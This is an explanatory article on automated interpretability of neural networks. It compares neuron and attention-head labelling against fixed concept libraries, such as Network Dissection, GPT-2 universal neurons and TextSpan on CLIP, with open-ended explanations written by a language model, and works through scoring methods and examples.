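# Fixed Hypothesis Libraries and Open-Ended Explanation in Automated Interpretability

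## Two ways to say what part of a network does

Automated interpretability uses software, usually another AI model, to attach human-readable meanings to the parts of a neural network. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies a network's internal computations as well as its answers. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), explains that developers choose a training procedure but not what the network learns from it. Automated interpretability is needed because training produces a very large set of numbers that nobody wrote and nobody can read directly.

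Researchers have labelled network components in two ways. Both produce hypotheses, which are proposed meanings for a component, such as "responds to words that follow a comma". One method checks every component against a fixed library, a set of candidate hypotheses chosen before scoring begins. The other shows a language model examples of a component's behaviour and has it write an open-ended explanation, a description that doesn't have to come from a list of permitted answers.

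### Neurons, attention heads and features

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token as a long list of numbers, and updates those lists layer by layer. Attention heads move information between tokens. For example, a head processing the word "she" may draw on a name several sentences back. Feed-forward blocks, also called MLPs, transform each token's numbers separately. Heads and blocks both add their results to each token's list, which is called the residual stream. Because the results are added, researchers can study each contribution separately.

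A neuron is a single unit inside a feed-forward block. For each token, it takes a weighted sum of the incoming numbers, passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function and outputs one number, its activation on that token. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, count a neuron as having fired when its activation is positive, though many studies use a much higher threshold. An attention head is larger and outputs a list of numbers for each token, so anyone scoring an explanation of a head must first decide what to measure. Many heads nonetheless have recognisable functions. Feldhus and Kopf cite work on a translation model in which some heads attended to adjacent tokens, some followed grammatical dependencies and some focused on rare words.

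Many neurons are hard to label because they are polysemantic, which means that they respond to several unrelated things. Barez and colleagues use a stricter definition, which requires that two distinct concepts each produce large activations and that changing those activations affect the model's behaviour on both. The standard explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) explored in small artificial networks. A network can represent more concepts than it has neurons if it encodes each concept as a combination of neurons, but single neurons then respond to a mixture of concepts. In those toy networks, some neurons responded to one concept and others were polysemantic, even within one layer, and the same is true of real networks.

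Researchers try to undo the mixing with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a second, smaller network trained on the internal states of the first. It takes the list of numbers at some layer, expands it into a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero, and then approximately rebuilds the original from the few nonzero entries. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises using many entries at once. Each entry in the longer list is an SAE feature, which corresponds to a direction in the model's internal state and, like a neuron, has an activation on each token.

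SAE features are often easier to describe than neurons, but a good description of a feature does not prove that the model uses that feature. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared ordinary SAEs with versions that had some parts frozen during training. Automated explanations, tested on a random sample of 200 features from each, scored nearly as well for the frozen versions as for the fully trained ones. An explanation can correctly describe when a feature activates even if the autoencoder's training did little to shape that feature.

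There are too many neurons and features to examine by hand. GPT-2 XL, a small model by present standards, has 307,200 neurons. At one minute each, a full-time reader would need about two and a half years. According to *DECODE* (2026), a study of failures in automated labelling, a typical SAE for one location in one model has between 16,384 and 262,144 features. The *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper* (2025) describes SAEs that Google has released for every layer and sublayer of five Gemma 3 models. Even at the small end of the range, three SAEs in each of thirty layers would give about 1.5 million features. Automation makes labelling at that scale feasible, but no person will ever check most of the labels. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) repeats an earlier warning that automated labels are only hypotheses about what the features represent.

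### Claims about inputs and claims about outputs

"This neuron is about commas" could be an input-based or an output-based explanation. An input-based explanation describes which inputs activate a component, and an output-based explanation describes what the component does to the model's output once it is active. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) separates the two by splitting the network at the component. The input-based explanation approximates the function from the text to the activation, and the output-based explanation approximates the function from the activation to the final output. Because these functions are different, a correct explanation of one can be useless as an explanation of the other.

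OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* gives the example of a neuron that activates on periods. It might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might add one to a count of sentences. The same texts would activate it in both cases. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature whose effect on the output differs in content from the texts that activate it. The feature activates mainly on sentences about business and financial competition, and when active it makes the model more likely to produce words about war. Together, the two descriptions cover trade wars, bidding wars and culture wars, which neither description captures alone.

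To measure how often the gap matters, the same group compared descriptions written from the texts that most strongly activated a component with descriptions written from the words the component promoted. For the input test, a language model was given a description and wrote five sentences that should activate the component and five that should not. The description passed if the first five produced the higher average activation. For the output test, a judge model was given three sets of generated text, only one of them produced with the component turned up, and had to pick the set that matched the description. On neurons from Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, descriptions based on activating texts passed the input test 85.6% of the time, against 71.2% and 74% for two kinds of output-based description. The output-based descriptions did better on the output test. Across the models and component types,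 the margins were often large, up to 15 to 30 points, and descriptions that combined both sources generally did best.

Some newer tools separate what activates a component from what it does to the output from the start. *ADAG* (2026), a system for describing groups of components, uses one prompt to describe what activates a neuron and another to describe what the neuron promotes or suppresses. Most work on both fixed libraries and open-ended explanation still concerns inputs, so an unqualified label is best read as a claim about inputs.

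### A shared notation

Oikarinen and colleagues also supply a notation that covers both approaches. The activation vector *a* lists the component's activation on each input in a set. The inputs may be whole texts, single tokens or images. The concept vector *c* lists whether a hypothesis holds for each of the same inputs, with 1 for yes, 0 for no, or a number in between for "probably". A score *s*(*a*, *c*) measures how well the two vectors agree.

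Their worked example is an imaginary neuron that activates on pets, with six pictures as inputs. The last column gives the intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of pictures where both the neuron is active and the hypothesis holds, divided by the number where at least one is true.

| | dog | cat | dog | bear | monkey | flamingo | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation vector *a* | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
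| *c* for "dog" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |
| *c* for "cat" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| *c* for "pet" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| *c* for "animal" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

"Dog" loses points because it is too narrow, and "animal" loses points because it is too broad. Other formulas for *s* treat these two errors differently, so the choice of formula can change which explanation scores highest.

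Oikarinen and colleagues fitted 19 studies into this form, including evaluations that look very different from each other. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) took *c* from human labels on images and used IoU as the score. OpenAI took *c* from a language model's guesses about a neuron's activations and used correlation. Fixed libraries and open-ended explanation differ earlier in the process, in where the hypothesis comes from. With a fixed library, every *c* can exist before anyone has looked at the component, and the procedure computes *s*(*a*, *c*) for each entry and keeps the entry with the highest score. With open-ended explanation, *a* comes first. The language model receives part of *a* and proposes a hypothesis, and the matching *c* is worked out only after that.

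The hypothesis and the values of *c* don't have to come from the same source. People can write a list of hypotheses and have a language model label the texts, or they can judge a sentence that a language model wrote. The notation assumes one number per input, so Oikarinen and colleagues leave out attention heads. It also covers only input-based claims. Testing an output-based claim requires changing the activation and observing the effect on the output.

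### One neuron, both procedures

Suppose a neuron fires on any word right after a comma. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes real neurons like this, which fire according to the preceding token.

A researcher using a fixed library chooses the possible explanations before looking at the neuron. The library might hold two hundred properties of a token, such as being a digit, standing inside quotation marks, starting a sentence, following a punctuation mark or following a comma. Software marks every token in a collection of texts for each property. The researcher then runs the model on the same texts, records the neuron's activations and compares them with each set of marks. In this example, "follows a comma" matches best. "Follows a punctuation mark" matches less well because it also covers the words after periods and semicolons, where the neuron's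 activation is zero. Without the comma entry, "follows a punctuation mark" would rank first with a middling score. The researcher could tell from that score that the fit is poor, but not what the better explanation would have been.

The open-ended procedure needs no prepared library. The researcher runs the model over many texts, picks out the passages in which the neuron fired most strongly, and shows them to a language model with the active words marked. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) call this language model the explainer in their class notes, *Automated Interpretability*. Its explanation might be "the word after a comma". A second model, the simulator, gets this explanation and some new text, without the real activations, and predicts how strongly the neuron will fire on each word. The explanation scores highly if the predicted activations closely match the real ones.

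The typical mistake is also different. If the strongest passages all happened to be recipes, the explainer may write "ingredients in a list", which fits everything it saw. If the new text is also full of recipes, the simulator will predict well and the wrong explanation will score highly. Testing on a contract or a news story would reveal the error, because the neuron also fires after commas in text with no ingredients.

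Neither procedure shows what the neuron is for. It may make "and" or "which" more likely as the next word, or help the model track its position in a list. To find out, the researcher would have to force the activation up or down and see how the model's predictions change.

### From visual vocabularies to written explanations

Barez and colleagues recount how early researchers, in 2015 and 2016, inspected single neurons in language networks by hand and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or line length. *Network Dissection* automated this work for image networks in 2017, using a fixed vocabulary of 1,197 visual concepts. In 2022 Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues objected in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* that a label set chosen in advance cannot reveal novel or unexpected behaviour. They collected about 60,000 human descriptions of what activated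 some 20,000 units in vision networks, and trained a captioning system, MILAN, to describe new units. OpenAI applied free description to a language model in 2023, when it had GPT-4 explain every neuron in GPT-2 XL, and other groups soon used the same method on SAE features. By 2024 the MILAN line of work had produced MAIA, an agent that proposes a hypothesis, tests it with experiments and revises it. MIT CSAIL's *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* presents this as a remedy for earlier labelling tools, which mostly produced one-shot guesses.

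### What to ask of a label

To rely on a label, readers need to know what the method could express. MILAN's free-text descriptions included "splashes of water", which had no clear equivalent in the fixed vocabularies of the time. Bau and colleagues acknowledged that their own method gives a low score to a unit that matches an understandable concept if that concept is missing from the data. Free text can express more, but a network may use a concept that has no natural description in human language. A short sentence about a polysemantic neuron will also often name only one of its meanings.

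How a label was scored also matters. The same label can score well on the passages that produce the strongest activations and badly on ordinary text. With a large library, the best of a thousand scores will look respectable partly by luck. Feldhus and Kopf point out that with a simulator, it is hard to tell whether a high score reflects a good description or the simulator's skill at spotting patterns.

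The comma neuron's label would be wrong if the neuron stayed at zero after some commas, or activated strongly with no comma before. Such cases turn up only if someone looks where they might be, so Oikarinen and colleagues insist on testing an explanation with inputs that were not used to produce it. Even then, the result holds only for the kind of text tested. OpenAI warned that its high-scoring explanations might do very poorly on unfamiliar text, because they describe a correlation and leave out the mechanism behind it.

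## Testing neurons against a fixed list of properties

Researchers test a whole network against a fixed library by scaling up the procedure from the comma example. They label every token for every property on the list, score every neuron on each property, and keep a neuron's best match only if its score is above a threshold. For image networks, they label pixels instead of tokens.

Rules about characters, as in the comma example, are exact. Grammatical labels are harder to assign because they apply to whole words, and a token may be only part of one. In *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) tested SAE features in the language model Llama-3-8B against part-of-speech labels. They gave each word the activations from its first token because they worried that averaging over all its tokens would dilute the signal. Using the last token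 would also be reasonable, since the model has read the whole word by then, but it would change some scores.

### Several hundred tests on GPT-2

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues applied the procedure to retrained copies of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024). They compared five copies that differed only in the random numbers used to start training, and looked for neurons that activate on the same inputs in every copy. Over 100 million tokens, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in one medium-sized copy passed their cut-off. They called these neurons universal and expected them to be easier to interpret than the others.

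The researchers wrote several hundred automated tests after inspecting many universal neurons by hand. Some tests check the characters in a token, for example whether it is all capitals or contains a digit. Others use labels from spaCy, a software package that marks each word's part of speech, grammatical role and details such as number and tense. This library of tests was fixed before the scoring, but the researchers had already seen some of the neurons when they wrote it.

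The score is the reduction in variance, also known as variance explained. Variance measures how widely a set of numbers spreads around its average, and the score measures how much of a neuron's spread disappears once the tokens are sorted by the label:

score = 1 − [(1 − β) · σ²(*v* | *y* = 0) + β · σ²(*v* | *y* = 1)] / σ²(*v*)

- *v* is the list of the neuron's activations, one per token.
- *y* is the label for the property, 1 for tokens that have it and 0 for tokens that don't.
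- β is the fraction of tokens with the label 1.
- σ²(*v*) is the variance of the activations over all tokens.
- σ²(*v* | *y* = 1) and σ²(*v* | *y* = 0) are the variances among the tokens with and without the property.

The expression in square brackets is the average variance left inside the two groups. If the label has nothing to do with the neuron, the groups are as spread out as the whole and the score is 0. The score is 1 only if the neuron has one fixed activation on every token with the property and another on every token without it.

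Suppose that a property holds for 2% of tokens. The neuron's activation has a mean of 4 and a variance of 1 on those tokens, and a mean of 0.1 and a variance of 0.05 elsewhere. The average variance within the two groups is 0.98 × 0.05 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.069. The gap between the means adds 0.02 × 0.98 × 3.9², or about 0.298, for a total variance of 0.367. The score is therefore 1 − 0.069/0.367, or about 0.81. The label is exactly right, but its score is below 1 because activations vary within both groups and a yes-or-no label cannot account for that variation.

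A label twice as broad would cover the same tokens and an equal number of irrelevant ones. The labelled group would then mix activations near 4 with activations near 0.1, raising its variance to about 4.33. The average variance within the groups would rise to 0.221, and the score would fall to about 0.40. A label that covers only half of the right tokens does equally badly, because the other half end up in the unlabelled group and raise the variance there.

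| Label | Share of tokens labelled | Average variance inside groups | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 2% | 0.069 | 0.81 |
| Twice as broad | 4% | 0.221 | 0.40 |
| Half as broad | 1% | 0.220 | 0.40 |

A score of 0.40 therefore does not show whether the label is too broad or too narrow. For a yes-or-no label, the score is the square of the label's correlation with the activations. The score also depends on how common the property is. If the means and variances stay the same but the property holds for only one token in 5,000, the exact label scores about 0.06, because small fluctuations on all the other tokens now make up most of the total variance. A single threshold for every property would reject many correct labels for rare properties.

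### The neuron families

The most common type that Gurnee and colleagues found was the unigram neuron, which activates on one word or word piece and little else. These neurons are mostly in the first two layers and often have several near-duplicates. A common word such as "on" can have four tokens, depending on whether it is capitalized and whether a space precedes it, and some of the duplicates respond differently to these forms. One subclass, the alphabet neurons, activates most strongly on a single letter and more weakly on tokens that begin with it. Gurnee and colleagues found universal alphabet neurons for 18 of the 26 letters.

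The group used the spaCy labels to find syntax neurons, which respond to features such as negation, plurals or particular verb forms and occur throughout the network. Position neurons respond to a token's position in the text, regardless of which token it is. Yes-or-no labels suit these neurons poorly, so the group scored them by mutual information, which measures how much the position reveals about the activation. Semantic neurons respond to topics or contexts, such as places in Canada, places in Japan or text that isn't in English. Simple rules cannot label topics, so the group used records of each text's source and topics that a statistical model had extracted and people had named. This left many interpretable neurons without a label.

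One family was found only because somebody noticed a single odd neuron. Much like the imaginary comma neuron described earlier, it seemed to depend entirely on the previous token, and activated when that token contained a comma. The tests at that point labelled the current token, so "contains a comma" would have scored close to zero, because the neuron fires on the token after the comma, which could be almost anything, and not on the comma itself.

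Gurnee and colleagues then shifted all the labels by one place, so that each token carried the label of the token before it, and reran the unigram tests. They found many more previous-token neurons, most often in layers 4 to 6. The shift created a second test from each existing one, so nobody had to write new properties. But the original list already included commas, and a person had to look at a neuron to see that the position was wrong.

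The same tests also work on a neuron's outputs. Multiplying its output weights by the matrix that turns the model's final state into token scores gives one number for each token. That number estimates how much the neuron raises or lowers the token's chances. Gurnee and colleagues ran the tests on these estimates instead of on activations. They found one neuron that promotes numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are probably years, another that suppresses tokens containing an open parenthesis, and a third that promotes tokens beginning with a space and suppresses those that don't. Almost all the universal neurons in later layers fit one of these patterns. The estimates cover only a neuron's direct effect on particular tokens, so they miss cases such as entropy neurons, which adjust the model's overall confidence.

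### Network Dissection and its labelled pixels

The procedure is older than the language models in these examples. For Network Dissection, Bau and colleagues merged five image collections that people had already labelled, mostly pixel by pixel, with objects, parts of objects, scenes, materials and textures. Software then labelled the colours, using eleven names. A pixel can have several labels, so a black pixel on a cat's front leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

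A unit in an image network produces a map of activations across the image. For each unit, Bau and colleagues found the activation level it exceeded at only 0.5% of positions in the whole dataset. They enlarged each map to the size of its image, marked the regions above that level, and computed the intersection over union between those regions and the regions labeled with each concept. A unit counted as a detector for its best-matching concept if the score was above 0.04.

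*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that the 0.04 threshold is surprisingly low and that Bau and colleagues did not justify it. Even in the network with the best results, few units passed, and only about a quarter of the concepts matched any unit. The scores are low partly because of the method. Since a unit marks only about 0.5% of positions, a concept that covers 5% of the pixels could not score much above 0.10 even if every marked position lay inside it. On their project page, Bau and colleagues show labelled units from one large network with scores between about 0.09 and 0.29. They also report that moving the threshold changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks. The ranking is therefore better supported than the claim that any one unit near the threshold detects a particular concept, such as dogs.

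Human raters checked the labels more directly by looking at the image regions that most strongly activated each unit and judging whether the label described most of them. Among units that people could interpret, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels in the last convolutional layer of one network, compared with 91% of human-written labels. In the first layer, they accepted 37% of the automatic labels and 82% of the human-written ones. Bau and colleagues attribute the weak first-layer result to the list, which had too few colours and textures to describe what those units respond to.

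The 0.5% cut-off also matters, because it limits the test to a unit's strongest activations. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) found that lowering the cut-off favours some categories of label over others. They instead divided each neuron's activations into several ranges, from weak to strong, and searched for a separate label for each.

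### Joining concepts with AND, OR and NOT

Combining a library's entries lets it describe more properties than the entries can individually. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, extended Network Dissection to logical formulas such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". There are too many formulas to test them all, so they used beam search. The program keeps the ten best formulas, extends each with one more concept, scores the results and keeps the best ten again. It repeats this until the formulas reach a set length.

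For one unit, the best single-concept label was "bullring", with an intersection over union of 0.05. A formula of ten concepts raised that to 0.17 by adding pitches, tennis courts, baseball fields and similar places and excluding football fields. The unit evidently detects sports fields in general. Across all units in the layer, the average score rose from 0.059 for single concepts to 0.099 for formulas of up to ten.

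Some of that rise comes from having more formulas to choose from. A single concept also counts as a formula, so allowing longer ones can raise the best score but not lower it, and La Rosa and colleagues caution that length can inflate the measure artificially. Mu and Andreas therefore read the formulas for 128 randomly chosen units. They judged that 69% described a meaningful combination and that 31% joined at least some unrelated concepts, as a polysemantic unit would. One of the meaningful formulas was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". All three have vertical rails, but the dataset had no label for these, so a person had to work out the connection from the pictures.

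Mu and Andreas also tried the method on a language network that judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their library contained the 2,000 most common words, spaCy's part-of-speech tags and several degrees of word overlap between the two sentences. Several neurons followed crude rules, such as favouring "contradiction" when the word "man" appears in the first sentence but not the second. In this network, the better a formula explained a neuron, the less accurate the network was on inputs that activated that neuron (a correlation of −0.60). In the image network, the correlation was positive (0.31). A neuron that a short list of word rules describes well may have learned a bad shortcut.

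Later work has addressed two practical weaknesses. The first is that beam search can miss the best formula. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, published the first method guaranteed to find it under the usual restrictions on how concepts combine. They found that 10–40% of the beam-search explanations were not the best available when concepts overlap. The second weakness is the cost of having people label pixels. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) instead uses image models that can outline any concept a researcher names. Researchers are therefore no longer limited to existing labelled datasets, but they still have to choose the list of concepts before scoring begins.

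### Calibrated concept profiles

Another problem with labels on ordinary data is that properties tend to occur together. In Python code, the word "for" usually starts a loop. A neuron that only detects the word would score well on "starts a loop", and a larger sample of code would not reveal the mistake. *Calibrated concept profiles* (Wilam, November 2026) addresses this by generating the test data and adding control sets. Its library consists of 188 of Python's grammatical constructs and built-in names, and the model is OpenCoder-1.5B, which has 147,456 neurons.

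Wilam tests each construct with three sets of short programs. For the loop, set A contains real "for" loops. Set B contains the word "for" in other roles, such as in a comment, in quoted text or as part of a variable name. Set C is ordinary code, chosen without regard to any construct. The program that writes these examples picks surrounding details, such as variable names, nesting and length, at the rates found in about 253,000 public Python files.

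The measurement uses each neuron's activation *x* at the first token of the construct. Some neurons normally vary more than others, so a difference of 0.5 could be large for one and trivial for another. Wilam therefore converts each activation to *z* = (*x* − μ₀)/σ₀, where μ₀ and σ₀ are the neuron's mean and standard deviation on set C at the same kind of position. The neuron's entry in the profile is its average *z* over set A minus its average *z* over set B. An entry of 2 means that the neuron's average activation is two standard deviations (σ₀) higher for the loop than for the word alone. The 5% of neurons with the largest entries are the construct's carriers.

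Wilam measures the noise by generating sets A and B twice, with the same basic code shapes but different names and surroundings, and comparing the two profiles. For the typical construct, the profiles were nearly identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.986, where 1 means the same pattern. Nine checks, two of them mandatory, then test whether the profiles can be trusted. One mandatory check shuffles the A and B labels, and the other compares two halves of the same set. Neither should produce a profile as large as the real one. On the 31 constructs with the necessary data, the real profile was typically about eleven times as large as nearly all of the shuffled ones.

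The other seven checks limit what can be concluded from the profiles. Changing the mix of surrounding details shifted a typical profile more than twice as much as regenerating the programs did, so a profile describes a construct only within a stated mix of code. For eight constructs, including the "for" loop, the neighbouring code in sets A and B differed more than the design allowed. Correcting for this shifted the loop's profile but did not change which neurons were identified as its carriers.

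With these controls, Wilam could test whether neurons respond to the word or to its role. Python also uses "for" in comprehensions, a compact way of building a list. The carriers for the two uses overlapped by about 0.25, compared with 0.05 expected by chance and 0.87 between two profiles of the same construct, so the word alone doesn't determine which neurons respond. Wilam also switched the carriers off and measured the model's errors where the grammar dictates the next token. By the end of training, this increased errors more than switching off an equal number of random neurons for 14 of the 16 constructs with such places. This is evidence that the carriers affect the model's output as well as respond to its input. So far, the method has been tried on one model and one programming language.

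### What a fixed list makes possible

Once the labels exist, each test takes little computation, because the reduction in variance can be calculated from running totals of the activations and their squares, for all tokens and for those with each property. Gurnee and colleagues calculated that storing every activation from two models over their 100 million tokens would take 36 petabytes, so they kept running totals instead when they compared neurons across copies. Three hundred properties and 98,304 neurons make more than 29 million pairs. Scoring them requires no calls to another language model, but with that many pairs, some will match by chance.

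The results are also exactly repeatable, because the same texts, labels and formula always give the same score. A language model asked to describe a neuron twice may write two different descriptions. If two groups get different scores, they can look for the label, threshold or text sample that differs. Wilam published the full set of generated programs to allow such checks, with a record of every random choice made in generating them.

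Testing every neuron against the same list also lets researchers count matches and compare results. Bau and colleagues used this to test whether individual units are more interpretable than arbitrary mixtures of units. They applied a random rotation to the 256 units of one layer, which replaced each unit with a weighted mixture of all of them. The rotation loses no information, and a network adjusted for it would give exactly the same answers. Yet the number of distinct concepts that matched a unit fell by 80%, so the original units aligned with human concepts more than arbitrary mixtures do. Such a count would be much harder with free-text descriptions, because two differently worded descriptions can mean the same thing.

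A fixed list can also produce informative negative results. In *Induction Meets Biology*, Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026) studied two models, ESM-3 and ESM-C, that read proteins as sequences of amino acids. Their list contained each of the 20 standard amino acids, groups of amino acids with similar chemistry or a similar effect on a protein's shape, and "inside a repeated segment". They scored each neuron against each property by how well the neuron's activation separates tokens with the property from tokens without it, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Among neurons scoring at least 0.75, several in ESM-3 matched amino acids known to break up spiral structures in proteins, but none in ESM-C did. Pomerants and colleagues suggest the difference may come from training, since ESM-3 also learned from data on protein structure and function. An explainer's failure to mention these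 amino acids would be weaker evidence that ESM-C lacks such neurons, because nobody would know whether the explainer had checked for them.

Bondielli and colleagues found no one-to-one match between SAE features and parts of speech. It took 498 features in total to cover at least 95% of the words in every category, and many of these features also fired on words from other categories. A simple classifier could still recover the parts of speech from those 498 features about as well as from the full set, so the grammatical information was present but spread over groups of features.

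A negative result covers only the neurons that were scored and the properties that could be measured. Pomerants and colleagues scored only the neurons that mattered for recognising repeated segments, about 3% of those in ESM-C, so a spiral-breaking neuron could exist among the rest. Nineteen of Wilam's 188 constructs failed a preliminary check because the model's tokeniser merges or splits their symbols inconsistently. Failing to find a clear carrier for those constructs would not be evidence that none exists.

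## Describing attention heads from a fixed pool of sentences

The tests described so far match a label against a single number for each token or image position. An attention head outputs a long list of numbers, which can change in many ways at once between inputs. For example, a head that tracks colour in an image model may push the model's state in one direction for red pictures, another for green ones and a third for sepia photographs. The label "is red" describes only the first of these directions. A fuller description needs several labels, each tied to a direction, and a score for how much of the head's variation they cover together.

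*Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2023) introduces TextSpan, a method of this kind for the image model CLIP. TextSpan's fixed library is a pool of several thousand sentences.

### A space that images and sentences share

CLIP consists of two networks, one for images and one for text, that turn pictures and sentences into vectors (lists of numbers) in one shared space. Training on batches of captioned pictures makes each picture's vector point in nearly the same direction as its own caption's vector and away from those of the other captions. CLIP can then classify a picture by comparing it with one sentence per class, such as "An image of a Chihuahua", and choosing the closest.

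The image network is a transformer with image patches as tokens, so its final representation is a sum of contributions from heads and feed-forward blocks, as in a language model. Apart from a normalisation, the last step is a linear map into the shared space. Applying that map to one head's contribution gives a vector that researchers can compare directly with sentences.

Gandelsman and colleagues chose which heads to describe using mean-ablation, which replaces a component's contribution with its average over many images. In ViT-L, the middle-sized of three versions, they ablated every feed-forward block at once. Accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, fell only from 75.25% to 74.12%. Ablating all the attention layers except the last four also made little difference, so they described the 64 heads in those four. They measured only what a head adds directly to the final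 representation, so a head that acts through later layers could look unimportant. TextSpan describes a head's output but not its attention pattern, which other researchers study with programs that imitate it.

### Choosing sentences by the variance they explain

The researchers run the model on *K* images and record the head's contribution to each. For a set of sentences *T*, the variance explained is

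V(*T*) = (1/*K*) · Σ ‖Proj_*T*(*c*ₖ − *c*_avg)‖²

- *c*ₖ is the head's contribution on image *k*, and *c*_avg is its average over all the images.
- Proj_*T* keeps the part of an arrow that some weighted mixture of the sentences' arrows can reproduce, and drops the rest.
- ‖ ‖² is the squared length of what remains, and Σ adds it up over the images.

Dividing V(*T*) by the head's total variance gives the share of the variance explained. Unlike the neuron tests, this score needs no image labels, because CLIP's text network provides the direction for each sentence.

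There are far too many possible sets to try them all. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, finds the best directions exactly, but those directions come without names. TextSpan builds its list one sentence at a time:

1. Multiply each sentence's arrow by the head's output on every image (a dot product), which gives one number per image.
2. Pick the sentence whose numbers vary most across the images.
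3. Remove that sentence's direction from all the head's outputs and from all the other sentences.
4. Repeat until the list is long enough.

*ResiDual Transformer Alignment with Spectral Decomposition* (Basile, Maiorca and colleagues, 2024) showed that this method is nearly the same as simultaneous orthogonal matching pursuit, an older signal-processing algorithm.

Suppose a head's output has only two numbers, and the pool holds three sentences. "A red image" points along (1, 0), and "a dark image" points along (0, 1). "A sunset" points along (0.8, 0.6), because sunsets are both reddish and dim. The head's outputs on four pictures, after subtracting their average, are (2, 1), (2, −1), (−2, 1) and (−2, −1), so the total variance is 5.

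| Sentence | Dot products with the four outputs | Variance, round 1 | Arrow after removing "red" | Variance, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A red image | 2, 2, −2, −2 | 4 | | |
| A sunset | 2.2, 1, −1, −2.2 | 2.92 | (0, 0.6) | 0.36 |
| A dark image | 1, −1, 1, −1 | 1 | (0, 1) | 1 |

"A red image" is chosen in the first round and explains 80% of the variance. After the removal step, "a dark image" comes second, and the two sentences together explain all of the variance. Without that step, "a sunset" would come second, although most of its score comes from variance that "a red image" already explains.

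If "a red image" is removed from the pool, "a sunset" is chosen first and explains 58%. "A dark image" is chosen second, and together they again explain 100%. The head hasn't changed and has no special connection with sunsets, but "a sunset" is now first on its list. A full score shows that the chosen sentences span the head's output, but other sentences could have spanned it equally well. The score also doesn't depend on sign. If every output in the example were reversed, the variances and the list would stay the same, so a list can show that a head separates red pictures from others but not which way it pushes them.

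### How much of the model sixty sentences keep

Gandelsman and colleagues built the real pool by asking ChatGPT for short, general characteristics of images. They then asked for more examples of patterns they had noticed, such as colours and letters, which brought the total to 3,498 sentences. As in the GPT-2 neuron tests, the library was fixed before the scoring but not written blind.

To test the lists, the group replaced the output of each of the 64 heads with its projection onto the sentences chosen for that head, and set everything else to its average. With 60 sentences per head, ImageNet accuracy was 72.77%, compared with 75.25% for the full model. Averaging the feed-forward blocks alone accounts for about 1.1 points of the 2.5-point drop.

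The group also ran TextSpan on two other pools of the same size, one of the 3,498 most common English words and one of random vectors that corresponded to no text. The general pool of ChatGPT sentences gave higher accuracy than either at every list length tested, from 10 to 60. A fourth pool held 28,767 sentences that ChatGPT wrote about the ImageNet classes without naming them. It gave higher accuracy than the general pool when the lists were short, but about the same at 60.

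The geometry gives a reason to expect little difference at 60 sentences. Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026) analysed the weights of the same model in *From Weights to Concepts* and split each head into 64 directions, which cover essentially everything it can write. Sixty sentences with distinct directions therefore cover nearly the whole output, whatever the sentences mean, so the 72.77% figure is weak evidence that they are good names. The advantage over random arrows in short lists is better evidence, because ten sentences can cover only a small part of the output, so the choice of sentences matters more.

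Many of the lists have a clear theme. One head's first five sentences are all about shapes, including an isosceles triangle and an oval. Other lists are about letters, colours, textures or the number of things in the picture. The group checked some of these in ways that don't depend on variance. They retrieved the images whose head output was closest to the top sentence, and these generally matched it. They also mapped which patches contributed to a sentence. For a head that seemed to track geographical location, the patches that contributed to "Photo taken in Paris, France" showed the Eiffel Tower. Some lists have no obvious theme. The sentences in one describe a pin, a thimble, a bookmark, a pen and a picture taken in Rwanda. The group lists gaps in the pool as one possible reason for such cases.

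### Removing the location heads

Descriptions are more useful if they predict what happens when someone changes the model. Gandelsman and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds, a dataset that pastes photographs of water and land birds onto water or land backgrounds. CLIP often relies on the background and mistakes a land bird over water for a water bird. The usual measure is worst-group accuracy, the model's lowest accuracy across the four combinations of bird and background.

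The group read the TextSpan lists, assigned a role to each head by hand, and mean-ablated every head they had marked as tracking location. As a control, they ablated ten random heads, repeated this five times and reported the best result.

| Model | Unchanged | Random heads removed (best of five) | Location heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 45.6% | 52.3% | 57.5% |
| ViT-L | 47.7% | 57.7% | 72.9% |
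| ViT-H | 37.2% | 37.0% | 43.3% |

In ViT-L, removing the location heads raised worst-group accuracy by 25 points. The best random removal raised it by 10, so some of the improvement may not depend on choosing the right heads. But this is a strict control, since it takes the best of five random removals, and removing the location heads did better in all three models. In ViT-L, the gain came almost entirely from the two mismatched groups. Accuracy fell by one point on water birds over water and hardly changed on land birds over land. The gain was much smaller in ViT-H, where accuracy on water birds over water also fell, from 69.8% to 62.3%.

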